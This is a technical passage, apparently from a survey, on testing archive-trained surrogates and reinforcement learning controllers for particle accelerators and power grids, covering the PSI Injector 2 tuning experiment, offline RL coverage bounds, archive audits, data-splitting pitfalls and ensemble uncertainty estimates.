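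The first events also did not show how large a later one could be. A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025. Then, on 22 July 2026, a fault in the same area caused a much larger loss, which Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, put at about 3,800 MW, with a peak frequency of 60.092 hertz. According to PJM, the region's grid operator, voltage rose when the first data centres disconnected, and the high voltage caused a second group of about 1,100 MW to disconnect. The 2024 record contained no second round of disconnections like this.

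Engineers also remove unusual periods when they clean the data. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (2026) uses an archive that retains 4,393 of the 5,136 Slovenian grid states whose stability a campaign tried to assess. The recorded reasons for failed assessments include unexpected arrangements of lines and switches, so the cleaned archive is probably more uniform than the grid was. However, heavily loaded states were comparatively well represented in this archive and mild ones were underrepresented, so the missing states are not always the dangerous ones.

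Upgrades and changes in how people use the plant create operating regimes with no history. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) estimates that demand fell by about 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany during the first 2020 lockdowns. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) tested a standard forecasting model trained on data from 2012 to August 2019. Its average error was 1.39% in the months before the lockdown and 4.83% in the first month of it. Working days had come to resemble Saturdays, and the model kept predicting too much demand.

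The dates and temperatures this model received were ordinary, but people's ability to go to work had changed, and the archive did not record that change.

### The PSI Injector 2 campaign

*First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how gaps in archived data affect a learned controller on a real accelerator. The experiment tested whether a controller could tune a cyclotron, Injector 2 at the Paul Scherrer Institut (PSI) in Switzerland, with little human help. In a cyclotron, protons spiral outward through a magnetic field and gain energy from RF resonators on each turn. Injector 2 feeds a larger cyclotron that delivers the world's most intense continuous proton beam. Most of the researchers work for Transmutex, a company that plans to drive nuclear reactors with cyclotrons.

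Injector 2 has four resonators. When fewer are on, or their voltage is lower, the protons need more turns to reach full energy, and the turns lie closer together. This makes it harder to extract the outermost turn without losing beam. The team tested five configurations, which took 60, 72, 73, 74 and 89 turns.

They first built a surrogate from the archive to predict the beam's phase (its timing relative to the accelerating field) at eight probes from 21 inputs, 14 of them controllable settings. The training set had about 27 million samples, one every 200 milliseconds, covering about 63 days of operation across three periods. In 2023 the machine ran on two double-gap resonators and a low-voltage cavity that evens out the acceleration. From May to July 2024 it ran on the two double-gap resonators alone, and from August to December 2024 it ran on those two and a single-gap resonator. The cavity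 and all three resonators were never on together in these periods.

On held-out data, the surrogate had an R² of 0.99. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the measured values, so 1 is perfect. The team held out about a million samples from the middle of each period. This is a harder test than picking samples at random, which would put nearly identical samples, taken 200 milliseconds apart, in both the training and held-out sets. But for every held-out sample, the training set still contained similar samples from the same weeks and the same configuration. Pooling the periods can also raise R², because a model that predicts the large differences between configurations can score well even if it predicts the effect of a small coil adjustment poorly.

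The controller learned on the real machine at a beam current of 20 microamperes, one hundredth of the 2-milliampere maximum. At that current the beam carries about 1.4 kilowatts, so a mistake does little damage. At each step, the controller set 12 small correction coils, the main coil and one resonator voltage, then waited 10 seconds for the beam to settle. Its reward rose as the phases got closer to their reference values and beam losses shrank, and fell if it used the correction coils heavily. An attempt could last up to 40 steps and succeeded once the phases were within about 1 degree of their reference values.

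The team added a two-stage interlock to the machine's standard protection. The interlock triggered when a phase reading became invalid, losses passed a threshold, or the extracted current moved more than 20% from its nominal value. At the first stage, the software restored the last valid settings with a small random change, so that the controller would not repeat the error. If the beam did not recover in time, the second stage suspended the controller until the current had been steady for at least 40 seconds.

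| Turns | Resonators on | Starting point | Steps to converge | Hours | Interlocks in training (after convergence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 3 | From scratch | 535 | 4.0 | 21 (3) |
| 73 | 3 | Pretrained on surrogate | 291 | 2.3 | 12 (0) |
| 74 | 3 | Policy from 73 turns | 1,117 | 5.8 | 51 (3) |
| 89 | 2 | Unclear | 114 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 60 | 4 | From scratch | 217 | 2.1 | 4 (1) |

Haj Tahar and colleagues define convergence as the point after which every attempt succeeded within ten steps. At 73 turns, they trained one controller from scratch and another that had been pretrained on the surrogate. The pretrained controller learned faster and more smoothly, but they give no step count for the one trained from scratch, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The three resonators in use matched the last of the archived periods.

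The 74-turn result shows how narrow an operating regime can be. The controller started from the policy that had just worked at 73 turns, on the same three resonators, with one voltage about 7% lower. Yet it took longer to converge than any other and caused the most interlocks.

According to the paper's text, at 89 turns the pretrained controller was unstable and slow, while the one trained from scratch converged in 114 steps without an interlock. But the paper's summary table marks the 114-step run as pretrained. The table is more likely to be wrong, because the text draws conclusions from the pretrained controller's failure in several places, but the paper does not resolve the conflict.

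Haj Tahar and colleagues explain the failure as a mismatch between the regime the surrogate had learned and the one the machine was in. This is plausible, but it does not identify which conditions differed. At 89 turns, the machine ran on its two double-gap resonators, and the archive had two periods with exactly those resonators, so the number of resonators alone cannot have been what was missing. The difference may have been in the voltages, the magnet settings, the temperature or the number of turns. The team's measurements showed that the beam's response to a given setting changed with all the other settings, even at a fixed number of turns. The failure may also have been due to chance, since the paper describes one run for each starting point.

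After training, the policies ran the machine overnight at 74, 89 and 60 turns, without further learning. The software occasionally changed the settings at random to imitate drift. The policies corrected these changes and caused no interlocks. At 74 turns, losses rose gradually during the night, and half an hour of retraining the next day brought them back down.

Finally, the team took the policy trained with four resonators at 20 microamperes and raised the current in steps to 800, where the beam carries 58 kilowatts. At every level they disturbed the settings and let the policy restore the beam, which took at most five steps. At 800 microamperes it cut losses from 23.3 to 0.3 nanoamperes. Above 300, however, some of the random disturbances tripped interlocks before the controller could act, so the team narrowed the permitted range of settings and the size of each step. The final reward also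 fell from −0.041 at 50 microamperes to −0.069 at 800, closer to the success threshold of −0.08. The results are evidence that the policy works at currents far above the one it was trained on, but the tests stopped at 40% of the maximum current.

The experiment did not compare the controller with a conventional feedback system. Operators were generally quicker than the controller at setting up a new configuration. They took about 10 minutes for most changes, but the change to 89 turns took them 47 minutes, with seven interlocks.

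### Why a new controller seeks out the gaps

Unlike a forecasting model, a controller helps create the conditions it operates in, so the data it receives in service depends on its own actions, as Anzalone notes of reinforcement learning in general. A setting may be missing from the archive because operators tried it once and lost the beam, or because nobody has ever tried it. The surrogate cannot distinguish these cases, and if it happens to predict a good result, an optimiser will select that setting.

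The theory of offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from stored data without trying anything on the plant, has a measure of this problem. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, set out the standard version. Let d_new(s, a) be the share of steps at which the new policy is in state s and takes action a, counting later steps for less, and let d_old(s, a) be the share of that pair in the data. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

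C = max over (s, a) of d_new(s, a) / d_old(s, a).

The theory requires C to be finite. C is infinite if the new policy ever does something the data does not contain, because the ratio then has a zero in the denominator.

Suppose a machine runs at low or high beam current, and a controller can choose weak or strong focusing. The schedule fixes the current, which is high 20% of the time. A new controller, trained on a surrogate, always chooses strong focusing when the current is high, which operators almost never did in the past.

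| Beam current | Focusing | Share in archive | Share under new controller | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Low | Strong | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| High | Weak | 19.9% | 0% | 0 |
| High | Strong | 0.1% | 20% | 200 |

Here C is 200. Say that the surrogate's error in beam position averages 0.1 mm in the three familiar cases and 5 mm in the rare one. On the archive, its average error is

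0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 5 = 0.105 mm,

which looks excellent. Under the new controller it is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.08 mm,

ten times worse, although neither the surrogate nor the machine has changed. The coefficient gives a guarantee in advance: the average error under the new policy is at most C times the average error on the data. In this case the guarantee is 200 × 0.105 = 21 mm. It holds, but it is far too loose to be useful.

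For a policy that acts over many steps, the quantity of interest is its expected total reward. With n independent records, Jiang and Xie show that one can estimate this to within roughly

V / (1 − γ) × √(C × log(F/δ) / n),

where V is the largest possible total reward, γ the discount factor, F the number of candidate functions that the method chooses among, and δ the chance that the bound fails. The set of candidates also has to satisfy a technical condition. Because C and n appear only as C/n, a policy with C = 200 needs 200 times as many records as one that behaves like the old operators. In the example, an archive of 10,000 records has just 10 from the pair that matters most.

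Knowledge of the plant can replace some data. If the unknown function is a weighted sum of known quantities, the records only have to vary in each direction that the new policy uses, and the guarantee can hold even where C is infinite. An engineer who knows that beam displacement is proportional to corrector current can predict the effect of 3 amperes from records at 1 and 2. This works until the magnet's iron saturates and displacement is no longer proportional to current.

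The bound is also of limited use for safety because it concerns expected reward, and a policy can have a high average reward while occasionally sending the beam into the wall.

### Auditing an archive

Nobody can compute C exactly for a machine with dozens of continuous settings, but engineers can look for operating conditions that would make it large. They need the archive and a list of the states and actions that the new controller would produce. They can generate the list by running the controller on the surrogate or a simulator, starting from every condition in which the controller will be allowed to act.

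The audit begins by checking which settings have occurred together. Suppose that two magnets have each run between 90 and 110 amperes, but operators always kept them within 2 amperes of each other. Settings of 92 and 108 amperes would pass a check of each magnet's range, even though the machine has never run with that combination. Plotting pairs of settings against each other reveals such cases. Checking every combination of all the settings isn't feasible. If engineers divide each of the PSI controller's 14 settings into only five bands, there are 5¹⁴, or about 6 billion, combinations, and 27 million samples could fill at most 0.44% of them.

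Nearest-neighbour distances work better when there are many settings. For each state and action on the controller's list, the engineers find the closest record in the archive. The pair (92, 108) is about 10 amperes from the closest record, which would be (99, 101). To learn what distance is normal, they measure how far archive records lie from their closest neighbours on other days. They exclude records from the same day because a record's closest neighbour is usually the one from a fraction of a second earlier. If those distances are typically 1 ampere, a distance of 10 amperes indicates a gap in the archive.

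The result depends on how the engineers scale the variables. A difference of 1 ampere may be trivial in one coil and serious in another, so they should weight each variable by its effect on the beam. Haj Tahar and colleagues did something similar when they trained their surrogate, giving the main coil ten times the weight of most other inputs.

Next, the engineers should count the separate occasions on which each regime occurred, rather than the samples, because a four-hour shift recorded at five samples a second yields 72,000 samples of what may be one condition. The definition of a regime can be too narrow. In the Slovenian archive, grouping the 4,393 states by which generators were running gives 4,153 groups, so almost every state is its own regime. Many of those generators were in neighbouring countries, and their status was a weak guide to whether two states of the Slovenian grid would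 behave alike. A definition can also be too broad and group states that behave differently, as "three resonators on" did at PSI.

The last check is to train the model without any data from one regime, test it on that regime, and repeat this for each regime. The test error estimates how accurate the model will be in a regime it has never seen. The PSI team had three archived periods, so it could have trained on two and tested on the third without using any beam time. A large error would have shown that the surrogate did not carry over from one configuration to another. A small error would have been weaker evidence that it did, because a future regime may differ from all the archived ones more than they differ from each other.

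*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends estimating coverage before deployment and, if it is poor, keeping the policy out of service until more data is available. This is sound advice, but no audit can reveal a gap in a variable that nobody recorded. The French forecasting model would have passed a check of dates and temperatures in March 2020, and no grid archive contained the data centres' counting rule. Engineers have to look for such variables by asking operators and equipment owners what else could change the plant's response.

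### Filling the gaps or avoiding them

Planned experiments give the most direct evidence, and they are often the only solution when the data come from a system under feedback or from settings that move together. In the regulator example, engineers can add a small random change r to each correction, so that u = −0.9d + r. The error becomes e = 0.1d + r. Because r is independent of the disturbance, engineers can compare e with r to find the true effect, 1 ampere per ampere, while the regulator keeps running. Jiang and Xie likewise point out that data from operators who always respond in the same way may be useless for judging a different policy, and that a little deliberate randomness fixes this.

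Such experiments take time. Suppose that a nudge shifts the beam's phase by 1 degree, that readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and that engineers want to measure the shift with a standard error of 0.1 degrees. If they compare n readings with the nudge and n without, the standard error is 0.5 × √(2/n), so they need n = 50, or 100 readings in total. At PSI's 10 seconds a step, 100 readings take 17 minutes. Repeating this for 14 settings takes almost four hours for one configuration at one beam current.

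If the effects add up, engineers can nudge all 14 settings at once in a balanced pattern and learn the same from a single set of 100 readings. But the combined nudges push the beam further, and the effects may not add up. The PSI team moved one setting at a time when it measured the beam's response, which is safer but cannot show how two settings interact.

Engineers have to simulate dangerous states, because no operator will bring a grid to the edge of collapse to collect data, and it matters which states they simulate. Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, trained simple classifiers to separate secure from insecure states on two test grids, with 39 and 162 connection points. They measured performance by F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Classifiers trained on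 states spread evenly over the possible settings scored 0.98 on similar test data, but on states close to the security boundary they scored 0.67 for the small grid and 0.42 for the large one.

Sampling states evenly had placed only about 3% of them near the boundary. Giraud and colleagues then wrote a search that moves from each starting point toward the boundary and collects states on both sides. Classifiers trained on this data scored 0.77 and 0.72 near the boundary, and their scores elsewhere fell little or not at all. This is a clear improvement, but the classifiers still make many mistakes near the boundary, where mistakes matter most.

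A simulator also includes only the behaviour its authors know about. After the 2024 event, NERC advised grid companies to require models of how large loads respond to disturbances, and the mandatory standards now in preparation are expected to cover such modelling data. Until companies have this data, their simulators will wrongly show the data centres staying connected through the third dip.

Data from a similar system can partly substitute for the missing data. Italy went into lockdown a week before France, and Obst and colleagues used the change in Italian electricity demand to correct the French forecast. Over the first two days, this cut the typical error from 3,005 to 1,984 MW. But Italian demand recovered sooner, and from mid-April the corrected forecast had an error of 6.09%, compared with 3.12% for the uncorrected one.

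The remaining option, restricted use, limits the controller to settings close to those in the archive. This uses no beam time and needs no simulator, but it rules out any better settings that operators never found. It suits accelerators better than grids. Accelerator staff choose the beam current and the configuration, so they can keep the whole machine within familiar conditions, and at PSI they narrowed the controller's range when the beam became more sensitive. A grid operator can restrict a learned controller's actions but cannot control the weather, the demand or the next fault. These can take the grid into conditions outside the archive even when the controller takes only actions found in it.

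## Testing a surrogate before using it for control

A surrogate can be wrong even when its archive covers the right conditions. Engineers testing one need to find out whether it reproduces the simulation or archive it learned from, whether that source matches the plant, and whether the surrogate is accurate enough for the decision it will be used to make. The first check is the easiest because it needs no time on the plant, but engineers learn little about the other two questions from a good result.

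### Matching the simulation and matching the machine

Two surrogates built at CERN performed well in tests against simulations but less well in tests against the accelerators. *Surrogate-assisted beam distribution shaping at the CERN Proton Synchrotron* (Remta, Dutheil and Velotti, 2026) describes work on the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS), which splits its beam to serve three experiments at once. The splitting loses up to 8% of the particles and makes the equipment radioactive. The team shook the beam vertically before extraction to thin out its middle, so that fewer particles would hit the splitters.

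The team trained a neural network on 100 simulations to predict the new beam shape, then tested it on 495 others. The test set was this large only because most of the simulations came after the training. The surrogate did well enough for the team to use it as a live check during measurements.

On the real machine, shaking the beam cut losses at the first splitter by up to 23.5%. The predicted losses followed the measured ones when the extraction lasted 4.8 seconds, but diverged from them under strong shaking when it lasted 1.2 seconds. Remta and colleagues have not established why, but they tentatively point to the device that shakes the beam, which had operational problems at the time. More test simulations would not have revealed such a fault, because the simulated device always delivers the commanded kick.

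The surrogate for the older Proton Synchrotron was trained on 2,738 simulations and matched its 686 test simulations much more closely. Yet it predicted the wrong beam profile at every setting the team tried on the machine. The team then adjusted the surrogate's inputs to fit five measured profiles. According to the fit, the shaking device delivers about 62% of its nominal kick, and one family of correction magnets is 5.7 times as strong as in the model. But separate measurements put the factor for the magnets between 1.5 and 1.8, so the fit had probably compensated for other errors. A surrogate adjusted this way can match the data for the wrong reasons, and may then fail at settings that weren't used in the fit.

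The accuracy a surrogate needs depends on the decision it supports. Suppose two settings cause true beam losses of 10 and 12 units. A surrogate that predicts 20 and 22 has large errors but still ranks the better setting first, while one that predicts 11.5 and 11 has much smaller errors and ranks them the wrong way round. When the decision depends on a limit, the absolute error matters. If the beam has 3 mm of room on each side of the pipe's centre, and the controller may steer it anywhere the surrogate predicts is within 2.5 mm of the centre, the surrogate's error has to stay below 0.5 mm in every condition where the controller will act.

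### Splitting the data

A random split of a time series, which the PSI team avoided, puts near-copies of training records in the test set. If 80% of the records go to training, the chance that at least one of a test record's two neighbours is in the training set is

1 − 0.2² = 96%.

When test records lie close in time to training records, a program that looked up the nearest training record and repeated its value would score very well without having learned how the plant responds. If a surrogate takes a window of past readings as input, consecutive inputs also overlap. With a window of 150 steps, they share 149. Engineers should therefore split the data into long blocks and discard at least one window's length of records between adjacent training and test blocks.

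Holding out whole days or runs is a harder test. Suppose that a beam position monitor's zero point shifts by about 0.5 mm at each maintenance stop, and that its readings otherwise scatter by 0.05 mm. With a random split, the surrogate trains on records from every run. It can learn each run's shift from other inputs that changed at the same stop, and its test error is about 0.05 mm. If the engineers hold out a complete run, the surrogate has no way to know that run's shift, and its typical error is

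√(0.5² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.50 mm.

The engineers should expect the larger figure after the next stop. One held-out run is only one test, so they should repeat the test with other runs held out.

The split should also imitate the planned use. If engineers intend to train a surrogate once and run it for three months, they should test it on the latest three months of data and train it only on earlier data. Anzalone describes controllers for an electron beamline at CERN that needed more steps, or failed, when researchers tested them weeks or months after training, because the machine had drifted.

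The last check in the archive audit uses the hardest split, which holds out an entire operating regime. Schram and colleagues did this with the Fermilab Booster archive by removing from the training data all records in which the current in the neighbouring Main Injector was near the top of its range. Three kinds of neural network reached an R² of 0.84 to 0.86 on data like their training data, but all three predicted less well in the held-out regime.

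### What an average score can hide

Consider a surrogate that predicts beam position. In 95% of the test cases the beam current is low, the position varies with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and the surrogate's typical error is 0.1 mm. In the other 5% the current is high and the position varies by only 0.5 mm around the same average. There the surrogate has the sign wrong and predicts −0.5 mm when the beam is at +0.5 mm, a typical error of 1 mm. Over all cases, the mean squared error is

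0.95 × 0.1² + 0.05 × 1² = 0.0595 mm²,

and the variance of the true positions is

0.95 × 2² + 0.05 × 0.5² = 3.81 mm².

The overall R² is 1 − 0.0595/3.81 = 0.98. For the high-current cases alone it is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, so predicting their average position every time would be more accurate. At high current, a controller using this surrogate would move a beam that was 0.5 mm off centre to 1 mm off centre. Scoring each regime separately would reveal the failure, as long as each regime has enough test cases.

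A surrogate can also score high easily if it predicts only one short step ahead. If a current varies by 1 ampere over a day but by only 0.01 ampere from one reading to the next, a model that always predicts "no change" has an R² of 1 − 0.01²/1² = 0.9999. Such a model is useless for control, because it predicts that no action has any effect. Engineers should therefore report how much the surrogate improves on a "no change" prediction.

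### How errors grow over many steps

When a controller trains on a surrogate, the surrogate starts from a real record, predicts the next state, and then uses that prediction as the input for the following step. Let eₜ be the gap between the predicted and the true state after t steps. Each new step adds a fresh error of at most ε. It also carries forward the existing gap, which the plant's response multiplies by at most some factor L. This gives

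eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·eₜ + ε.

Starting from e₀ = 0, the gap after n steps is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹), which is nε if L = 1 and ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) otherwise. For a surrogate of a magnet supply with an error of 0.01 ampere per step, the limits are:

| Factor L | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 A | 0.07 A | 0.10 A |
| 1.0 | 0.01 A | 0.10 A | 0.50 A |
| 1.1 | 0.01 A | 0.16 A | 11.6 A |

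All three surrogates would look identical in a one-step test. The gaps above are worst cases, in which every error pushes the same way. Random errors partly cancel, so with L = 1 the typical gap after 50 steps would be 0.01 × √50 ≈ 0.07 ampere. But ε may grow, because a drifting prediction can take the surrogate into states absent from its training data. The direct test is to start the surrogate from a recorded state, give it only the recorded settings and outside conditions, and compare its prediction with the record at the last step of the controller's planning period.

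### How an optimiser exploits errors

An optimiser tends to select settings whose performance the surrogate overestimates, and the resulting bias can exceed the surrogate's typical error. Suppose that 100 settings are equally good, and that the surrogate's error for each is random, with a standard deviation of 1%. The setting with the best prediction is then the one with the largest overestimate, which averages 2.5%. With 1,000 settings, the average is 3.2%. A test on randomly chosen settings would show a typical error of 1% and no bias.

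In *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing*, Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues (2023) used Bayesian optimisation to steer and focus the beam on a screen at ARES, an electron accelerator in Hamburg. When the beam missed the camera's field of view, the image software still produced a meaningless position and size. The optimiser's surrogate learned from these values and predicted good results where the camera could not see the beam, so the optimiser moved towards a false optimum. The team corrected this by subtracting a fixed penalty whenever the beam was out of view, but the optimiser could still take many arbitrary steps before it found the beam again.

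In *Model-free and Bayesian Ensembling Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Particle Accelerator Control*, Hirlaender and Bruchon (2020) built a check for exploitation into the training. They worked at FERMI, a free-electron laser in Trieste that produces light by overlapping an electron beam with a seed laser. Two mirrors, each with two adjustable angles, aim the seed laser. They trained several small networks on the same measurements to predict the light intensity after each mirror movement, and found that three networks were enough for a clear benefit. The policy trained only on the networks' predictions.

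After each round of practice, they tested the policy on every network separately. If the policy has learned something true about the laser, it should improve on all the networks, not just on one whose mistake it exploits. When too few networks showed an improvement, they stopped the round and could try the policy on the real laser. If it did badly there, they collected more measurements, retrained the networks and started again. They also limited each practice attempt to ten steps, so errors had little time to build up.

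Two versions of this method needed 450 and 500 measurements. Both reached 95% of the maximum intensity in all 50 of their final attempts on the real laser, in 4.5 and 3.3 steps on average. With a single network, the policy had not converged after 500 measurements. By the rule for failure-free trials given earlier, fifty successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, and the comparison with a single network is based on one test. The networks could also have agreed and all been wrong, since they learned from the same measurements. The trial on the real laser guards against that, and FERMI could run it because a badly aimed seed laser mainly reduces light output. With a powerful proton beam, engineers would need to run such a trial at low current first.

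### The Fermilab Booster controller

The best-known attempt to train an accelerator controller on an archive-based surrogate has not reached that kind of trial. *Real-time Artificial Intelligence for Accelerator Control* (St. John, Herwig and colleagues, 2020) describes work toward replacing the PID regulator of the Booster's magnet supply. The surrogate was a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next. It took the last ten seconds of five signals and predicted the next step, a fifteenth of a second later.

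The team trained and tested the surrogate on 250,000 steps (4.6 hours) of data from 10 March 2020, one of the 176 days in the archive. They used 175,000 steps for training and the other 75,000 for testing, and the test error was consistent with the training error. This is fair evidence that the surrogate had learned how the system behaved that day, but not that it would be accurate on other days. The team planned to cross-validate on other data later.

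The team judged the surrogate adequate partly from a plot in which the surrogate received fresh measurements at every step. But the policy trained in 50-step episodes, during which the surrogate relied at least partly on its own predictions. The plot does not show how inaccurate those predictions had become by the fiftieth step.

The policy roughly halved the regulation error on the surrogate. Its test episodes started from records it had not trained on, but the team took these from the surrogate's training data so that the surrogate would respond reliably. The policy did worst during a six-second extraction from the Main Injector, which it had encountered only four times, though it still beat the PID regulator there.

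The comparison may also be biased towards the policy. The PID regulator's error came from the recorded data, which included random scatter, while the policy's error came from the surrogate. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average outcome and leaves out unpredictable scatter, so part of the improvement could come from the missing scatter. Running the PID rule on the surrogate too would have settled this, but the problem of data recorded under feedback would remain.

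The hardware results are stronger. The team put the policy on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with configurable circuits, and tested it on a bench. Each decision took microseconds, well within the 67 milliseconds available. With sufficient numerical precision, the chip made the same choice as the original software for over 99.5% of the test data. These results establish that the chip runs the policy quickly and accurately, but they don't establish that the policy is right for the Booster.

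Kafkes and Schram (2021) later improved the surrogate in *Developing Robust Digital Twins and Reinforcement Learning for Accelerator Control Systems*. They shortened its memory to one second, compared several sets of inputs and reported a policy two to four times better than the PID regulator, again inside the surrogate. They chose the inputs by training error, which tends to fall as a network receives more inputs, even if its predictions on new data don't improve. In November 2026, Anzalone's survey still described the controller as tested only on a bench.

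A newer Fermilab controller, for slowly extracting beam to the Mu2e experiment, was also still in simulation in 2025. *Fast Adaptive Neural Control of Resonant Extraction at Fermilab* (2025) says the controller's reliance on a fixed model is an obstacle to real use, and proposes a digital twin instead. Miceli and colleagues, also at Fermilab, propose a module that would score how well a virtual accelerator matches the real one. They also propose logging mismatches that no known variable explains.

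### From 300 simulated trials to 22 live ones

Kaiser, Xu and colleagues tested a simulation-trained policy on the ARES accelerator and measured how much of its advantage over Bayesian optimisation remained there (*Reinforcement learning-trained optimisers and Bayesian optimisation for online particle accelerator tuning*, 2024). The task was to set five magnets to give the beam a requested position and size. The policy had trained in a simulator that varied the magnets' misalignments and the incoming beam, so that it could not rely on one exact version of the machine. The Bayesian optimiser started without such experience and learned during each trial.

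| | 300 simulated trials | 22 live trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the learned policy did better | 96% | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Learned policy's median final error | 4 µm | 24 µm |
| Bayesian optimiser's error, by comparison | More than 10 times as large | About twice as large |

Differences in test conditions explain some of the decline. The real screen resolves only about 20 µm, so it could not have shown an error of 4 µm, and the policy had fewer steps in the live trials than in simulation. The 2023 version of the study adds that the policy may have slightly overfitted the simulator. The Bayesian optimiser, which learned on the machine itself, performed almost equally well in simulation and in the live trials.

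Thirteen wins in 22 is weak evidence by itself, since a fair coin would do at least as well 26% of the time. The halved error is better evidence that the policy's advantage is real. The live trials ran on nine days over an 82-day period, a wider sample than the Booster's single day. But before each shift the team aligned the incoming beam, which it would not do in normal operation. The team's simulations suggested that without this step the policy's results would have been 5% to 33% worse, and the Bayesian optimiser's 12% to 121% worse.

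The policies that the group discarded matter more when deciding whether to trust a simulated score. Many of them performed well in simulation, but some of these did not work at all on the real accelerator, so the simulated scores could not be used to tell which policies would transfer.

### An acceptance table

Engineers should set the pass criteria before seeing any results, and derive the error limit from the decision the surrogate will inform, as with the 0.5 mm limit in the steering example. The tests below run from least to most demanding.

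| Test | Data needed | Pass criterion | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the training source | Simulations, or whole days and runs, kept out of training | Error within the limit in every regime, and clearly lower than that of "no change" | That the source matches the plant |
| Unseen regime | All records from one regime, held out in turn | Error within the limit, or a rule that keeps the controller out of unseen regimes | Accuracy in regimes unlike any in the archive |
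| Many-step prediction | Recorded sequences as long as the controller's planning period | Error within the limit at the last step, with no fresh measurements of the predicted quantities | The effect of actions that past operators or regulators never took |
| Response to deliberate changes | Small planned changes to each setting on the plant, in each regime | Correct sign, and a size within a stated tolerance | The effect of larger changes and untested combinations |
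| Settings the controller prefers | The controller's own choices, repeated in a trusted simulation and then on the plant at low power | The predicted benefit appears and no limit is broken | Safety at full power |
| Live comparison | Paired trials against the existing controller, on many days and under normal conditions | An improvement too large to put down to chance, with no limit broken | Rare failures, and performance after the plant drifts |

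## Estimating the uncertainty of each prediction

Acceptance tests give a surrogate's typical error in each regime, but a controller acting on a single prediction needs an estimate of that prediction's error. Several methods attach an uncertainty, such as ±0.2 mm, to every prediction. The uncertainty should match the size of the actual errors and grow when the input is out-of-distribution. Accelerator studies suggest that matching the size of the errors is fairly easy, but that making the uncertainty grow for out-of-distribution inputs is harder.

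### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks that engineers train separately for the same task. Each network starts from different random values or sees a different part of the data. All of them fit the training data, but nothing forces them to agree where there is none. With m networks and predictions y₁ to yₘ, the ensemble's prediction is their mean ȳ, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation:

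σ = √( ((y₁ − ȳ)² + … + (yₘ − ȳ)²) / m ).

Suppose five networks predict how far a corrector magnet moves the beam. They were trained on records with magnet currents of up to 5 amperes, all at one beam energy.

| Situation | Five predictions (mm) | Mean | σ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 A, usual energy | 1.48, 1.49, 1.50, 1.51, 1.52 | 1.50 | 0.01 | 1.51 |
| 3 A, energy 25% higher | 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.3 | 1.60 | 0.42 | 1.20 |
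| 10 A, usual energy | 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 | 5.00 | 0.06 | 4.00 |

At the higher energy, the networks disagree. Their uncertainty is

σ = √((0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49) / 5) = 0.42 mm,

close to the actual error of 0.40 mm. At 10 amperes, all five agree and are wrong. Up to 5 amperes the beam moved 0.5 mm per ampere, and every network has continued that straight line. But the magnet's iron saturates, so the beam moves only 4 mm. The error is 1 mm, about 16 times the stated uncertainty.

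Adding more networks would not help, because each network's error combines an individual part with a part b that all the networks share. Averaging their predictions cancels the individual parts but leaves b, and the spread of the predictions measures only the individual parts. b can easily be large when the networks have similar designs and learn from the same data.

The spread of the networks' predictions also leaves out measurement noise. If the networks agree to within 0.01 mm but the position monitor's readings scatter by 0.1 mm, measurements will differ from the prediction by about 0.1 mm. Engineers can estimate the noise separately and combine it with the spread σ as √(σ² + noise²). *A Surrogate Model for Proton Spectrum Prediction to Map Transitions* (2026), on laser-driven proton beams, estimates the noise from the model's errors on its training data. Using an ensemble of five requires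 training five networks and running all five for each prediction.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's nodes at each training step so that the network does not rely on only a few of them. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction. It runs the same input through the network many times, with different nodes off each time, and takes the mean and standard deviation of the results. This needs only one trained network, but each prediction may take from five to more than a hundred passes.

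The spread depends heavily on p, which the engineers choose. Take a prediction of 2 mm that is the sum of 0.02 mm from each of 100 nodes. The software scales up the remaining nodes by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average at 2 mm, and the standard deviation is

σ = 0.02 × √(100 × p / (1 − p)).

This gives 0.067 mm for p = 10%, 0.020 mm for 1% and 0.006 mm for 0.1%. The formula does not include the amount of training data. The data affects σ indirectly, by shaping what each node contributes, but the method does not directly measure how far a new input lies from the data.

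Engineers can tune the dropout rate p until the spread of the predictions matches known errors. *Optimizing Dynamic Aperture Studies with Active Learning* (2024) used this method for predictions of beam stability at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which led to a dropout rate of 1%, 128 passes and an uncertainty of two standard deviations. The tuned rate suits data similar to the tuning data but may be wrong for other data.

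### Quantile regression

A network can also predict the limits of an interval directly. In quantile regression, engineers train one output to lie above 5% of the measured values and another to lie above 95% of them. Let ζ be the measured value minus the predicted one. For the quantile τ, the penalty is

τ·ζ if ζ is positive, and (1 − τ)·|ζ| if ζ is negative.

With τ = 0.95, an output that is 1 mm too low costs 0.95 and one that is 1 mm too high costs only 0.05, so training pushes the output up. It stops where raising the output slightly further would cost as much as it saves. If a fraction q of the measured values lies below the output, that point is

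q(1 − τ) = (1 − q)τ, which gives q = τ.

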